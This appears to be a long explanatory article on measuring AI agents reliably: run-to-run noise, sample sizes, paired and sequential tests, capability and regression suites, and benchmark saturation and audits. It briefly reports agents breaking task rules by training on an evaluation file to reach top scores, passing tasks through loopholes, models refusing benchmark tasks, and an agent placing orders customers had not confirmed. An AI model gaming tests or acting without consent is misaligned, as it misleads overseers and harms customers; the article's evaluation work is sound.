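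The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 points for the steadiest combination and 6.0 points for the least steady. Four of the 12 looked like this:

| Model and agent harness | Temperature | Average score | Lowest and highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8–32.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2–21.4% | 1.0 |
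| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4–26.4% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8–25.2% | 1.8 |

A developer who ran each version once could easily mistake a lucky run for a gain of two or three points.

Temperature 0 didn't make the results repeatable. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, and 0.7 to 1.5 at the settings the models' makers recommend. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests a server processes together, and this can change which token has the highest probability.

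A single different token can change the outcome of a trial. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a part of Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same in two trials at temperature 0. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one trial and "Let me check" in the other. In the first, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

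Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent works. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent, while Devstral-2, the third model, scored about the same at both settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the test then measures a different system from the one people will use. The shop should test its agent at the temperature it uses with customers.

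Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a tester needs to detect a real gain 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none:

runs per agent = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gain]²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Detecting a 1-point gain would take 8 runs for the steadiest combination and 51 for the least steady. Each run contains 500 trials, so 36 runs require 18,000 trials per agent.

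The exact numbers may not apply to the best current agents. The tested models had average scores between 16% and 64%, and the score of an agent that solves nearly every task can vary less.

### Fifty-two attempts at one task

Benchmark scores average over many tasks, which hides how much the results on any one task vary from run to run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (September 2026) repeated a single task 584 times. The agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw.

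In the main experiment, three agents each worked with two models, and each of the six pairings attempted the task 52 times. The pairings' average scores were within 0.0095 of each other, but a typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Scores therefore varied more between attempts by the same pairing than the averages did between pairings.

If a team compared two of these agents on the same model, with three attempts each, it would pick the weaker one 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 attempts per agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka based these estimates on gaps between agents that they chose after seeing the results, so a team planning a new comparison might need more attempts.

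Larger differences were easier to find. Switching to a bigger model raised the average score by 0.0091, a difference that would take about 21 attempts with each model to detect. A team that tried each model only once would see the smaller one score higher 28% of the time.

Running several attempts was more useful for getting one good result. Keeping the best of three improved the typical score by 0.0081. But ten of the 312 attempts broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the evaluation file. These ten included the seven highest scores, so a team has to check for rule-breaking before it picks the best attempt.

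### More trials or more tasks

Running the same tasks again shows how much the agent's results vary on those tasks, but not how much the score depends on which tasks were chosen. If the shop had written more tasks about damaged furniture and fewer about lamps, its agent might have scored five points lower.

Miller puts both sources of variation into one formula. For n tasks with K trials each:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

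Extra trials reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both. In Miller's example, the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Going from one trial per task to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds.

The shop usually cares about future customers, so both variance terms matter. If it cares only about the tasks in its suite, it can ignore the variance between tasks.

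Counting every trial as independent evidence is a common mistake that can make the margin of error too small. Suppose the agent attempts 50 tasks 20 times each, always passes 45 of them and always fails the other five. Its score is 90%. A formula that treats the 1,000 trials as unrelated gives a margin of about ±2 points. But every trial of a task gave the same result, so the repeats added nothing. The evidence comes from only 50 tasks, and the margin for new tasks of the same kind is about ±8 points.

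The shop can avoid this by first averaging the trials of each task, then calculating the margin from the 50 averages. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles the same problem by resampling whole groups of related trials instead of individual trials. Tasks can also be related, for example when ten of them concern the same order. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage.

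### Comparing two versions task by task

To find out whether a new prompt is better, the shop should run both versions on the same tasks and compare the results one task at a time. In this invented example, each version attempts five tasks ten times:

| Task | Old prompt | New prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a broken lamp | 100% | 90% | −10 |
| Refuse a refund after the deadline | 80% | 70% | −10 |
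| Cancel an order before dispatch | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Pass a complaint to a manager | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| Refund one of three linked orders | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Average | 72% | 62% | −10 |

Someone who saw only the two columns of scores might conclude nothing, because the scores within each column range so widely. If these were results from two unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 22 points. But the difficult tasks are difficult for both versions, so subtracting task by task removes most of that spread. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the five differences divided by the square root of five, or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −19 to −1, so the new prompt is probably worse. (With only five tasks the interval is rough, and a real suite should have many more.)

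Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest difference that can be detected on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, it is about 11 points when the comparison ignores the pairing, 8 points with pairing, and between 2 and 4 points with pairing and averaging over many answers per problem.

Averaging helps so much because pairing has already removed most of the variation between tasks. Wang found that the remaining variation usually comes mostly from the model's own inconsistency, which extra trials can reduce. On SWE-bench Verified, a difference between two models in training was 1.7 times its standard error with one answer per task. The difference was 3.5 times its standard error after Wang averaged the results over five successive saved copies of each model.

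When each version attempts each task only once, every result is a pass or a fail, and McNemar's test is the usual choice. It uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree. Suppose that in a suite of 200 tasks, 12 pass only with the old prompt and 4 pass only with the new one, so the score falls by four percentage points. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 16 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time. This result is weak evidence of a real decline, but it is a reason to run more trials.

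In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compared two setups on five coding tasks. One led the other by 0.054 overall, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. She then ran each setup three times, and the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero. The lead on that one task disappeared. The original lead had come from one unusually low score for the other setup.

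Pairing works only if both versions face the same task. Jarmak discarded one of her designs because one version received a modified copy of the code and the other the original. The shop should give both prompts the same database, simulated customer, graders, and time and memory limits. The limits alone can change the score. Alternating between the versions keeps a busy afternoon from affecting only one of them.

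### How many trials to run

Before running any trials, the shop should decide how many it needs, based on the smallest change that would affect its decision. If it would release a new prompt despite a one-point fall but not a three-point fall, the test has to be able to detect a three-point fall.

The simplest case is a comparison without pairing, in which every trial is independent of the others. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

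trials per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in pass rate | p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 57% | 0.485 | About 4,200 |
| 98% to 95% | 0.067 | About 585 |

A fall in pass rate from 60% to 57% takes about seven times as many trials to detect as a fall from 98% to 95%, although both are three points. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. An agent that normally fails 40 trials in 100 will often fail 43 or more in the next 100 by chance, while one that normally fails 2 will fail 5 or more much less often.

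The shop can therefore detect small declines with relatively few trials on tasks that its agent almost always passes, but only if the fault affects those tasks. If a new prompt causes the agent to make mistakes when a customer has three linked orders, the shop won't find the fault by running simple lamp refunds, even thousands of them. It still needs to include the harder tasks in one of its suites, even though their scores are noisier.

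Repeating the same tasks with both versions usually takes fewer trials than the formula for independent trials gives. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain took nine runs, or 4,500 trials per agent. For an agent that scores about 34%, the formula gives roughly 9,000. The fixed set needs fewer because many of its tasks almost always pass or almost always fail, so they add little variation, but the result applies only to that set.

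If the shop can't run enough trials, it should work out how large a fall it can detect with the number it can run. With 200 independent trials per version, it could reliably detect a fall from 98% to 92%, but would often miss a fall to 95%. Jarmak recommends giving no verdict when a test can't detect the difference that matters. A result of "no significant change" from such a test doesn't show that the versions are equally good.

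Significant results from small tests also overstate small declines. If a test can detect only large differences, a small real decline will reach significance only when chance makes it look bigger. If the shop measured the decline again with more trials, it would seem to have shrunk.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Fixing the number of trials in advance can be wasteful, because if a new prompt fails its first ten trials, there is no need to run the other 575.

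But the shop can't run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop at the first significant result, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely, as they did in the tests for a changed grader. *CELEUS* (2026) warns of the same problem with ordinary confidence intervals.

Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) traces them to Abraham Wald's work on quality control in factories. Wald's test compares two possibilities and keeps a running total of the evidence. Suppose the shop knows from long experience that its agent passes 98% of trials, and wants to check whether a new version's pass rate has fallen to 95%. The shop accepts a 5% risk of failing a good version and a 20% risk of passing a bad one.

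1. The total starts at zero.
2. Each pass adds log(0.95/0.98), or −0.031. A pass is only slightly more likely from the good version, so it says little.
3. Each failure adds log(0.05/0.02), or 0.916, because a failure is two and a half times as likely from the bad version.
4. The version passes if the total falls to log(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. It fails if the total rises to log(0.80/0.05), or 2.77. Otherwise the harness runs another trial.

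With these numbers, 51 passes in a row are enough to accept the new version, and four failures within the first 32 trials are enough to reject it. Wald's formulas give an average of about 110 trials if the agent still passes 98% of the time and about 117 if it has fallen to 95%. The real averages are somewhat higher, since one failure can push the total well past the limit. A one-sided test with a fixed number of trials would need about 190.

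All of these figures are lower than the 585 trials per version in the table, mainly because they leave out the uncertainty in the old pass rate. If the 98% pass rate came from only 100 trials, the shop should compare the two versions directly.

The shop might instead want to know the pass rate within a certain margin. *Knowing When to Stop* distinguishes tests that stop once there is enough evidence for a decision from those that stop once the estimate is precise enough. For the second kind, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid no matter when the tester stops. In either case, the harness should run the tasks in random order, because if the easy refunds come first, the test may stop before the agent has seen a difficult one.

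### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A test can use up its budget without enough evidence to pass or fail the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026), a report on a tool for testing agents after changes, therefore uses three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above the required level, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

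Suppose the shop requires a pass rate of 85%, and the agent passes 90% of its trials:

| Trials | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79–96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 83–94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | Just over 85% to 93% | Pass |

The observed pass rate is the same in every row. With only two verdicts, the shop would have to pass or fail the agent after 50 trials, even though its true pass rate could still easily be below 85%. These ordinary intervals don't account for repeated checks, so the shop should choose one row in advance instead of checking after each.

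Under Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions, the new version fails only if the decline is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. If the decline isn't significant, the new version passes only if the test had enough trials to detect a decline that matters. Otherwise the verdict is again inconclusive.

*AgentAssay* also includes Wald's test, and Bhardwaj reports that it needed 78% fewer trials than a fixed sample of 100. The evidence is thin, because every trial in that experiment passed, so it didn't show how well the test detects a falling pass rate. The test stopped after exactly 22 trials each time, the number of consecutive passes its settings required.

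Bhardwaj also reports that comparing "behavioral fingerprints", such as the number of steps and tokens in a transcript, detected changes 86% of the time when pass rates detected none. But he hadn't introduced any known faults, so it's unclear how many of those changes were harmless. He says experiments with deliberate faults are in preparation.

The report has a single author and covers three small scenarios, in which the models averaged about 106 to 561 tokens per trial. A real refund conversation, with a policy, tool results and an annoyed customer, would use far more tokens and leave more room for trials to diverge.

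Wald's method is well established independently of these experiments, but the number of trials it saves depends on the agent. The shop can measure this by deliberately breaking its own agent, for example by deleting the sentence about identity checks from the prompt, and counting how many trials the test needs to detect the fault.

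## Evals that measure what a system can do

The shop's agent already handles simple refunds almost every time, so more trials of that task would show little about what else it can do. To find that out, the shop needs a capability suite, made up mostly of tasks the agent fails today.

### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. A small suite is enough early on because changes to a new agent tend to have large effects. The shop could look through the conversations its staff had to take over. In one, a customer used a $20 voucher on $100 of goods and wants to return a $30 vase. Support staff know such cases best, and Anthropic encourages people close to customers to contribute tasks.

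Some public benchmarks start from real work too. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, writes that most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were things a contributor had had to do at work. Terminal-Bench-Science does the same for research, with 70 tasks from scientists' own workflows. The strongest model tested on the first release, Claude Opus 5, solved 30% of the tasks. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, likewise wants tasks with real business value that experts in the field have written or specified.

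A task that the agent always fails is useful only if someone can show that it's possible. The usual proof is a reference solution, but Bercovich adds that the solution must use the same information the agent has. If the solution to the voucher task just enters a refund of $24, its author may be relying on a discount rule that appears nowhere in the shop's systems. A better solution looks up the voucher, reads the rule and calculates the vase's share of the discount.

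The tasks should also vary in difficulty. A small improvement can show up on a task that the agent passes half the time, but a task that it never passes may show no change until the agent improves a lot. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites research in which keeping only the tasks of medium difficulty made agent benchmarks cheaper and largely preserved their rankings. The shop should still keep some tasks that its agent never passes, because a better model may pass them half the time next year.

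### Hard for the right reason

Task authors can easily make a task harder by leaving something out. Bercovich describes some who start with a working prompt and delete words until the agent fails. Others require an awkward output format, so the agent fails for putting a dollar sign in a number-only field.

Hints can expose this kind of difficulty. If the agent passes the voucher task 10% of the time, and 95% of the time once the prompt explains how the shop splits discounts, the task was mostly testing whether the agent could guess a policy. The low score then points to a gap in the shop's production prompt, which is worth fixing, rather than a limit of the model. But if the agent needs a hint about method to succeed, such as being told to check the voucher first, the difficulty lies in working out what to do, which is fair to test.

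Bercovich also compares the failures with the task author's account of what makes the task hard. If the author expects the discount to cause trouble but every trial fails on the date format, the task needs to change.

### Writing tests before the feature works

The shop can write these tasks before its agent can pass them. Anthropic recommends this partly because it forces a team to decide what the feature should do. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in an unusual case, and they will discover the disagreement when they write the pass criteria.

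A capability suite also prepares the team for new models. Anthropic says it often builds features that work only "well enough" today, as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. When a new model comes out, running the suite shows which of those features now work as hoped. A team without one may need weeks of testing to find out.

The results are most useful when the shop reports them by type of task. In this invented example, it has written tasks for three planned features:

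| Planned feature | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund one of several linked orders | 30% | 45% |
| Refund an order paid for in two currencies | 20% | 95% |
| Decide who is responsible for a lost parcel | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 50% |

The shop may soon be able to use the agent for refunds in two currencies, after checking that it is consistent enough, but should leave lost parcels to its staff. The average alone makes the agent look half ready for everything. Steunebrink similarly asks for benchmarks to produce diagnostic results as well as an average.

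An eval suite can miss a new ability if it tests the wrong kind of work. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests were one-shot, so the model had to answer once without working in steps, but its gains were on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built new agent tests, which gave it a clearer picture. Anthropic sells the model and gives no scores, so the example illustrates the problem more than it shows how large the gains were.

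### Graders for unfamiliar solutions

The advice to grade the result rather than the path applies especially here, because an agent that finally passes one of these tasks may do so in a way nobody expected. But rules that protect customers, such as the identity check, still apply.

Bercovich warns about graders built around a single solution. Running the reference solution won't reveal the problem, because the grader was designed to accept it. He suggests temporarily telling an agent which method to use. If a well-guided agent still can't produce an answer that the grader accepts, the problem is more likely in the grader than in the agent.

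Partial credit is especially helpful here because a pass rate can stay at zero while the agent improves. If the agent fails the voucher task in all 20 trials in both March and April, but finds the discount rule in 3 of the March trials and 15 of the April ones, partial credit shows the improvement. But partial scores can also hide the difficult part of a task. If an agent regularly completes 90 steps and misses the same five, Bercovich asks whether the task could consist of just those five.

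Someone still has to read the transcripts. Bercovich runs trials in batches of five and looks for what the failures have in common. Several agents reaching the same wrong answer is a warning sign, because the instructions may have a reasonable reading that the task's author overlooked. He finds language models helpful but not sufficient for reviewing tasks, and cites one that flagged a test as unfair because it assumed a person was less than three metres tall.

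The passes deserve at least as much attention as the failures. If the agent legitimately solves 5% of trials and passes another 5% by exploiting a loophole, half of its passes are false. At a 10% pass rate, 200 trials produce about 20 passes, so the shop can read them all.

### How a suite saturates

As the agent improves, there are more tasks that it always passes. These can't distinguish it from a better agent, and neither can tasks that both agents always fail. Suppose a suite has 50 tasks, and the old model always passes 45 of them and one of the five difficult ones that remain. A new model passes the same 45 and three of the difficult ones. The score rises only from 92% to 96%, although the new model solves three times as many difficult tasks.

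The same compression happens when tasks are not so neatly divided. An agent that halves its failures gains 25 points if it starts at 50%, but only two points if it starts at 96%. Anthropic warns that results near the top can be deceptive because a large improvement in ability appears as a small rise in the score.

Deleting the 45 easy tasks would change the scores to 20% and 60%. The difference would look more impressive, but it would still come from the same two tasks. To be confident that the new model is better, the shop needs more tasks that at least one of the models fails.

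Terminal-Bench's developers faced this problem with version 2.1, where the leading models had bunched together. For version 3.0 they collected harder and more varied tasks, and Terminal-Bench published scores on both versions:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
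| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points. Grok 4.5 fell from second place to fourth, but it had led the two models that overtook it by less than a point on the old version, so that order may have been due to chance. Version 3.0 had only 74 tasks, so some of its smaller gaps could also be due to chance.

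Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench introduced a rule for dropping saturated tasks, which are those that every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves five times out of five. (A family is a line such as Claude or GPT, and its classes range from small, cheap models to the largest.) The rule is strict. With nine models, a task is dropped only if all 45 attempts pass, so a task that each model passed 99% of the time would still stay in the benchmark more than a third of the time. Only two tasks met the standard. Besides these and the two with public solutions, the developers removed two tasks that models refused to do and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

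A strict rule makes sense for a public benchmark, because a task that only small models fail is still useful to someone choosing among them. The shop can act sooner and move a task to its regression tests once its own agent passes it reliably.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, separate saturation from stagnation. In both, the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart, but a saturated benchmark is also near its ceiling. If every model scores about 5%, the benchmark may become useful again when a better model arrives. They put a number on the crowding at the top:

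index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index approaches 1 as the top five converge. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation. But this count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. With 400 questions and scores of 90% and 86%, the index is 0.86 by their method and 0.05 with the real number. Using the real number of questions moved more than four-fifths of the benchmarks into a different category, although their ranking stayed similar. They also found no sign that keeping questions private delays saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

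### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A score can also stop rising because the remaining tasks are faulty. The best result on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug fixes described earlier, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the remaining tasks.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

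| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests check for things that the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The task describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading model was already within three points of that. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the tasks that a model had struggled with. The other 362 tasks may also have faults.

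GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of the unfair tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions, so their training data must have included this material. Scores could therefore rise because models had been trained on more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

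OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model can still pass a broken task, for example if the tests check too little.

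Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real software projects, where programmers wrote each task's tests to check one particular change. Making the tasks longer and harder doesn't make the tests fairer. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. This seems a reasonable minimum, and OpenAI's two audits show how much such reporting could reveal.

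### Credit beyond the reference

Better grading can partly restore a saturated benchmark's ability to distinguish agents, so a harder benchmark isn't always necessary. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that much saturation comes from reducing each trial to a pass or a fail. On SWE-bench Verified, they couldn't statistically separate any of the top ten agents, although these agents together had solved only 91% of the tasks. Stricter tests from another research project rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes and reduced the number of agents that couldn't be told apart from the leader from 23 to five.

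Dong and colleagues' clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with no perfect answer. Its official score divides the top ten models into three distinguishable groups. When they instead counted a run as a pass if it at least matched the median human contestant, all ten models tied, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant. Raising the threshold to the contest winner's score separated some of the newest models, but gave 89% of the older ones zero on every task.

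They propose a score that keeps rising after the agent passes the reference:

score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline), limited to between 0 and 3

Suppose the task is to speed up a database query, and the reference solution makes it twice as fast. An agent that matches the reference scores 1, and one that makes the query four times as fast scores 2. The upper limit on the score keeps one unusually high result from dominating the average. An invalid solution scores zero, however fast it is.

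Dong and colleagues reran some Terminal-Bench tasks that measure a quantity, such as a program's speedup, but score only whether the run passed. Three models tied on passes. On one task, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast and the other two 1.3 times as fast.

This solution suits only some work. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 compare a quantity with a threshold, but none of 20 tasks sampled from τ²-bench do. The shop's tasks are like those in τ²-bench, because a refund of $80 is either right or wrong. The shop could measure the cost of each successful refund separately, but it will still have to write harder tasks to find out what its agent can't do.

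### Testing whether a rise is real

At Arize's AI Agent Evals Conference in June 2026, Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra described a misleading improvement. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, wrote up the talk in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*.

Buleandra tested a newer model on tasks for an AI data analyst, and it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. He was about to send the result to Anthropic's researchers as evidence of a real advance, but read the transcripts first. The newer model had started adding LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows a query returns. This is a sensible habit, but it also avoided a defect in the harness. After he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

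Arize doesn't say what the defect was or how much of the nine-point difference remained. More trials wouldn't have helped, because the old model would have kept running into the defect and the new one would have kept avoiding it. The difference would only have looked more certain.

A team that sees such a rise can look for the cause in a few steps:

1. List the tasks whose results changed. A gain spread over many kinds of task is less likely to come from a single fault.
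2. For each of these tasks, put a failed transcript from the old model next to a successful one from the new model, and find the first point where they differ in a way that matters.
3. Check that the graders treated both trials alike, and that nothing else in the setup had changed.
4. Remove the suspected cause and run both models again.

The last step matters because a difference between two transcripts may be a coincidence. Buleandra could do it by repairing the harness. He could also have told the old model to use LIMIT clauses. If that had raised its score by several points, the new model's advantage would have been a habit that one sentence in a prompt could produce.

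Graders can create false differences too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a general-purpose agent that appeared to score 13 points lower than a specialised one on airline tasks. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so the harness graded only about half of its trials and recorded the rest as failures. Grading the missing half closed the gap. Liu recommends reporting the share of trials the harness graded, which takes no extra effort and would have exposed this problem immediately.

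### Revising a suite without losing the trend

These are all reasons to change a capability suite regularly. Terminal-Bench's developers argue that benchmarks are complex simulations that inevitably contain bugs, and that it is better to keep repairing, removing and adding tasks than to start again each time. The drawback is that old and new scores are no longer directly comparable.

Even dropping saturated tasks changes the scale. If the agent passes 40 of 50 tasks and the shop removes ten that every version passes, the score falls from 80% to 75% even though the agent hasn't changed. If the shop keeps replacing solved tasks with harder ones, the score could stay near 30% for years while the agent improves a great deal.

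This problem already affects public results. Dong and colleagues examined the reports that seven AI companies published with 57 leading models. Only about a third of the agent results in a report were comparable with those for the company's previous leading model. For the rest, the benchmark, its version, the task selection or the agent harness had changed.

A frozen suite would avoid the problem, but its scores can become misleading if it is kept too long. SWE-bench Verified scores still looked comparable over time, but they increasingly reflected faulty tests and memorised answers. For most decisions, the shop only needs to know whether the new agent is better than the current one, so it can run both on the latest version of the suite and doesn't need a long trend.

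When the trend does matter, the shop can rerun a few older agents on each new version to link the scales. Dong and colleagues tried this by splitting ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder, newer half. Rerunning only three reference agents linked the two scales to within one to three points of the result of rerunning every old model.

Changes to the graders need a similar check. Liu found that regrading saved trials with a newer grader could reorder a leaderboard even when the correction was right. In another case, a faulty check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message. Liu therefore recommends publishing a list of the verdicts that changed.

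This works only if the reference agents remain available. Providers withdraw old models, so at least one of the shop's reference agents should run on an open-weight model, whose files the shop can keep.

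## Evals that protect what already works

A prompt change that teaches the agent to split a voucher discount can also make it get the simple lamp refund wrong. The shop needs a regression suite to catch this. The agent should pass the suite's tasks almost every time, so that a failure usually means something has gone wrong.

### Where the tasks come from

The easiest tasks to write come from failures that the shop has already repaired. In Anthropic's worked example for engineering teams, the team behind each production incident writes an eval for it, which stays in the suite. Suppose the agent once refunded the same lamp twice. The shop would rebuild that conversation and database as a task, then run the faulty and repaired versions of the agent on it. If the faulty version passes every trial, the task probably doesn't reproduce the fault.

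Past incidents don't cover rules that the agent hasn't broken yet, so the shop also needs tasks for the behaviour it has promised. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes writing these promises as numbered rules that state what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must hold back because evidence is missing. An automated check confirms that every rule has at least one scenario and one grader.

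One of the shop's rules might forbid the agent from telling a customer that an order doesn't exist when the order database has failed to respond. Song has no controlled experiment showing that this method produces better agents, but the list is still useful because it shows which promises nobody has tested.

A summary score can hide such gaps. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, divide the tests for a food-ordering agent into 23 groups, four of which have no tests yet. Their report marks those four as uncovered instead of counting them as 100%. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that there is no accepted standard for when an agent's tests are sufficient, so a list of untested promises may be the shop's best guide.

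The remaining tasks come from the capability suite, once the agent passes them reliably. Anthropic calls this "graduating".

### Promoting a capability task

A few passes don't show that a task is reliable. A task with an 80% success rate passes five trials in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). If a capability suite has 30 such tasks and the team promotes every one that passes all five trials into its regression suite, about ten will qualify by luck. Each will then fail about one trial in five, and engineers will spend time investigating failures that no change caused.

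The shop should therefore run fresh trials before it promotes a task. The first five passes can't count towards the decision, because they are the reason the shop picked the task. It could require at least 19 passes in 20 new trials:

| True pass rate | Passes 5 of 5 | Passes at least 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 59% | 39% |
| 80% | 33% | 7% |

This keeps out most tasks that pass 80% of the time but still admits many that pass 90% of the time. Requiring 48 passes in 50 runs would admit only 11% of tasks that pass 90% of the time, but would admit 92% of those that pass 98% of the time.

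Someone should also read a few of the passing transcripts. Zhang and colleagues warn that a suite built on current behaviour can detect changes but can't show that the behaviour was right to begin with. If the state check accepts a $100 refund for an $80 lamp, that mistake will still pass after the task is promoted.

### Testing both sides of a behaviour

Fixing one failure can cause the opposite failure. Zhang and colleagues describe a food-ordering agent that sometimes placed orders the customer hadn't confirmed. After a batch of fixes, it failed to place orders the customer had confirmed in roughly half of the rounds during the affected period. Their model grader's overall score barely moved, and they found the problem only through exhaustive human review.

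A suite that tested only unconfirmed orders would have scored the new version as an improvement. To catch the regression, the suite also needed tasks in which the customer says "confirm" and the order must go through.

Anthropic's web-search evals also mix questions that need a search with questions that don't. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the evals, and Anthropic still adds examples as new problems come up.

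The shop can pair its tasks in the same way. For every customer who fails the identity check and must not get a refund, there should be another who passes and must get one. The shop should report the two halves separately, because an agent that refuses everyone would average 50%, and that figure alone wouldn't show why.

### Separate suites for separate questions

Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs one eval suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions. According to Anthropic, the company built its evals around three requirements for its editing agent: don't break things, do what the user asked, and do it well. Descript's staff first graded by hand, then moved to model graders, with criteria from the product team and periodic checks against human judgment.

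The shop has reason to copy this separation, because a combined score can rise while performance on the regression tasks falls. Suppose its agent passes 98% of the regression tasks and 30% of an equal number of capability tasks, for a combined score of 64%. A new model that scores 92% and 40% would raise the combined score to 66%, even though it fails four times as often on work customers already rely on.

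Descript's evals replay real user projects. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, report that the system produces figures for quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours after a model change, and that it now takes signs of user dissatisfaction as input. They don't say how many regressions it has caught.

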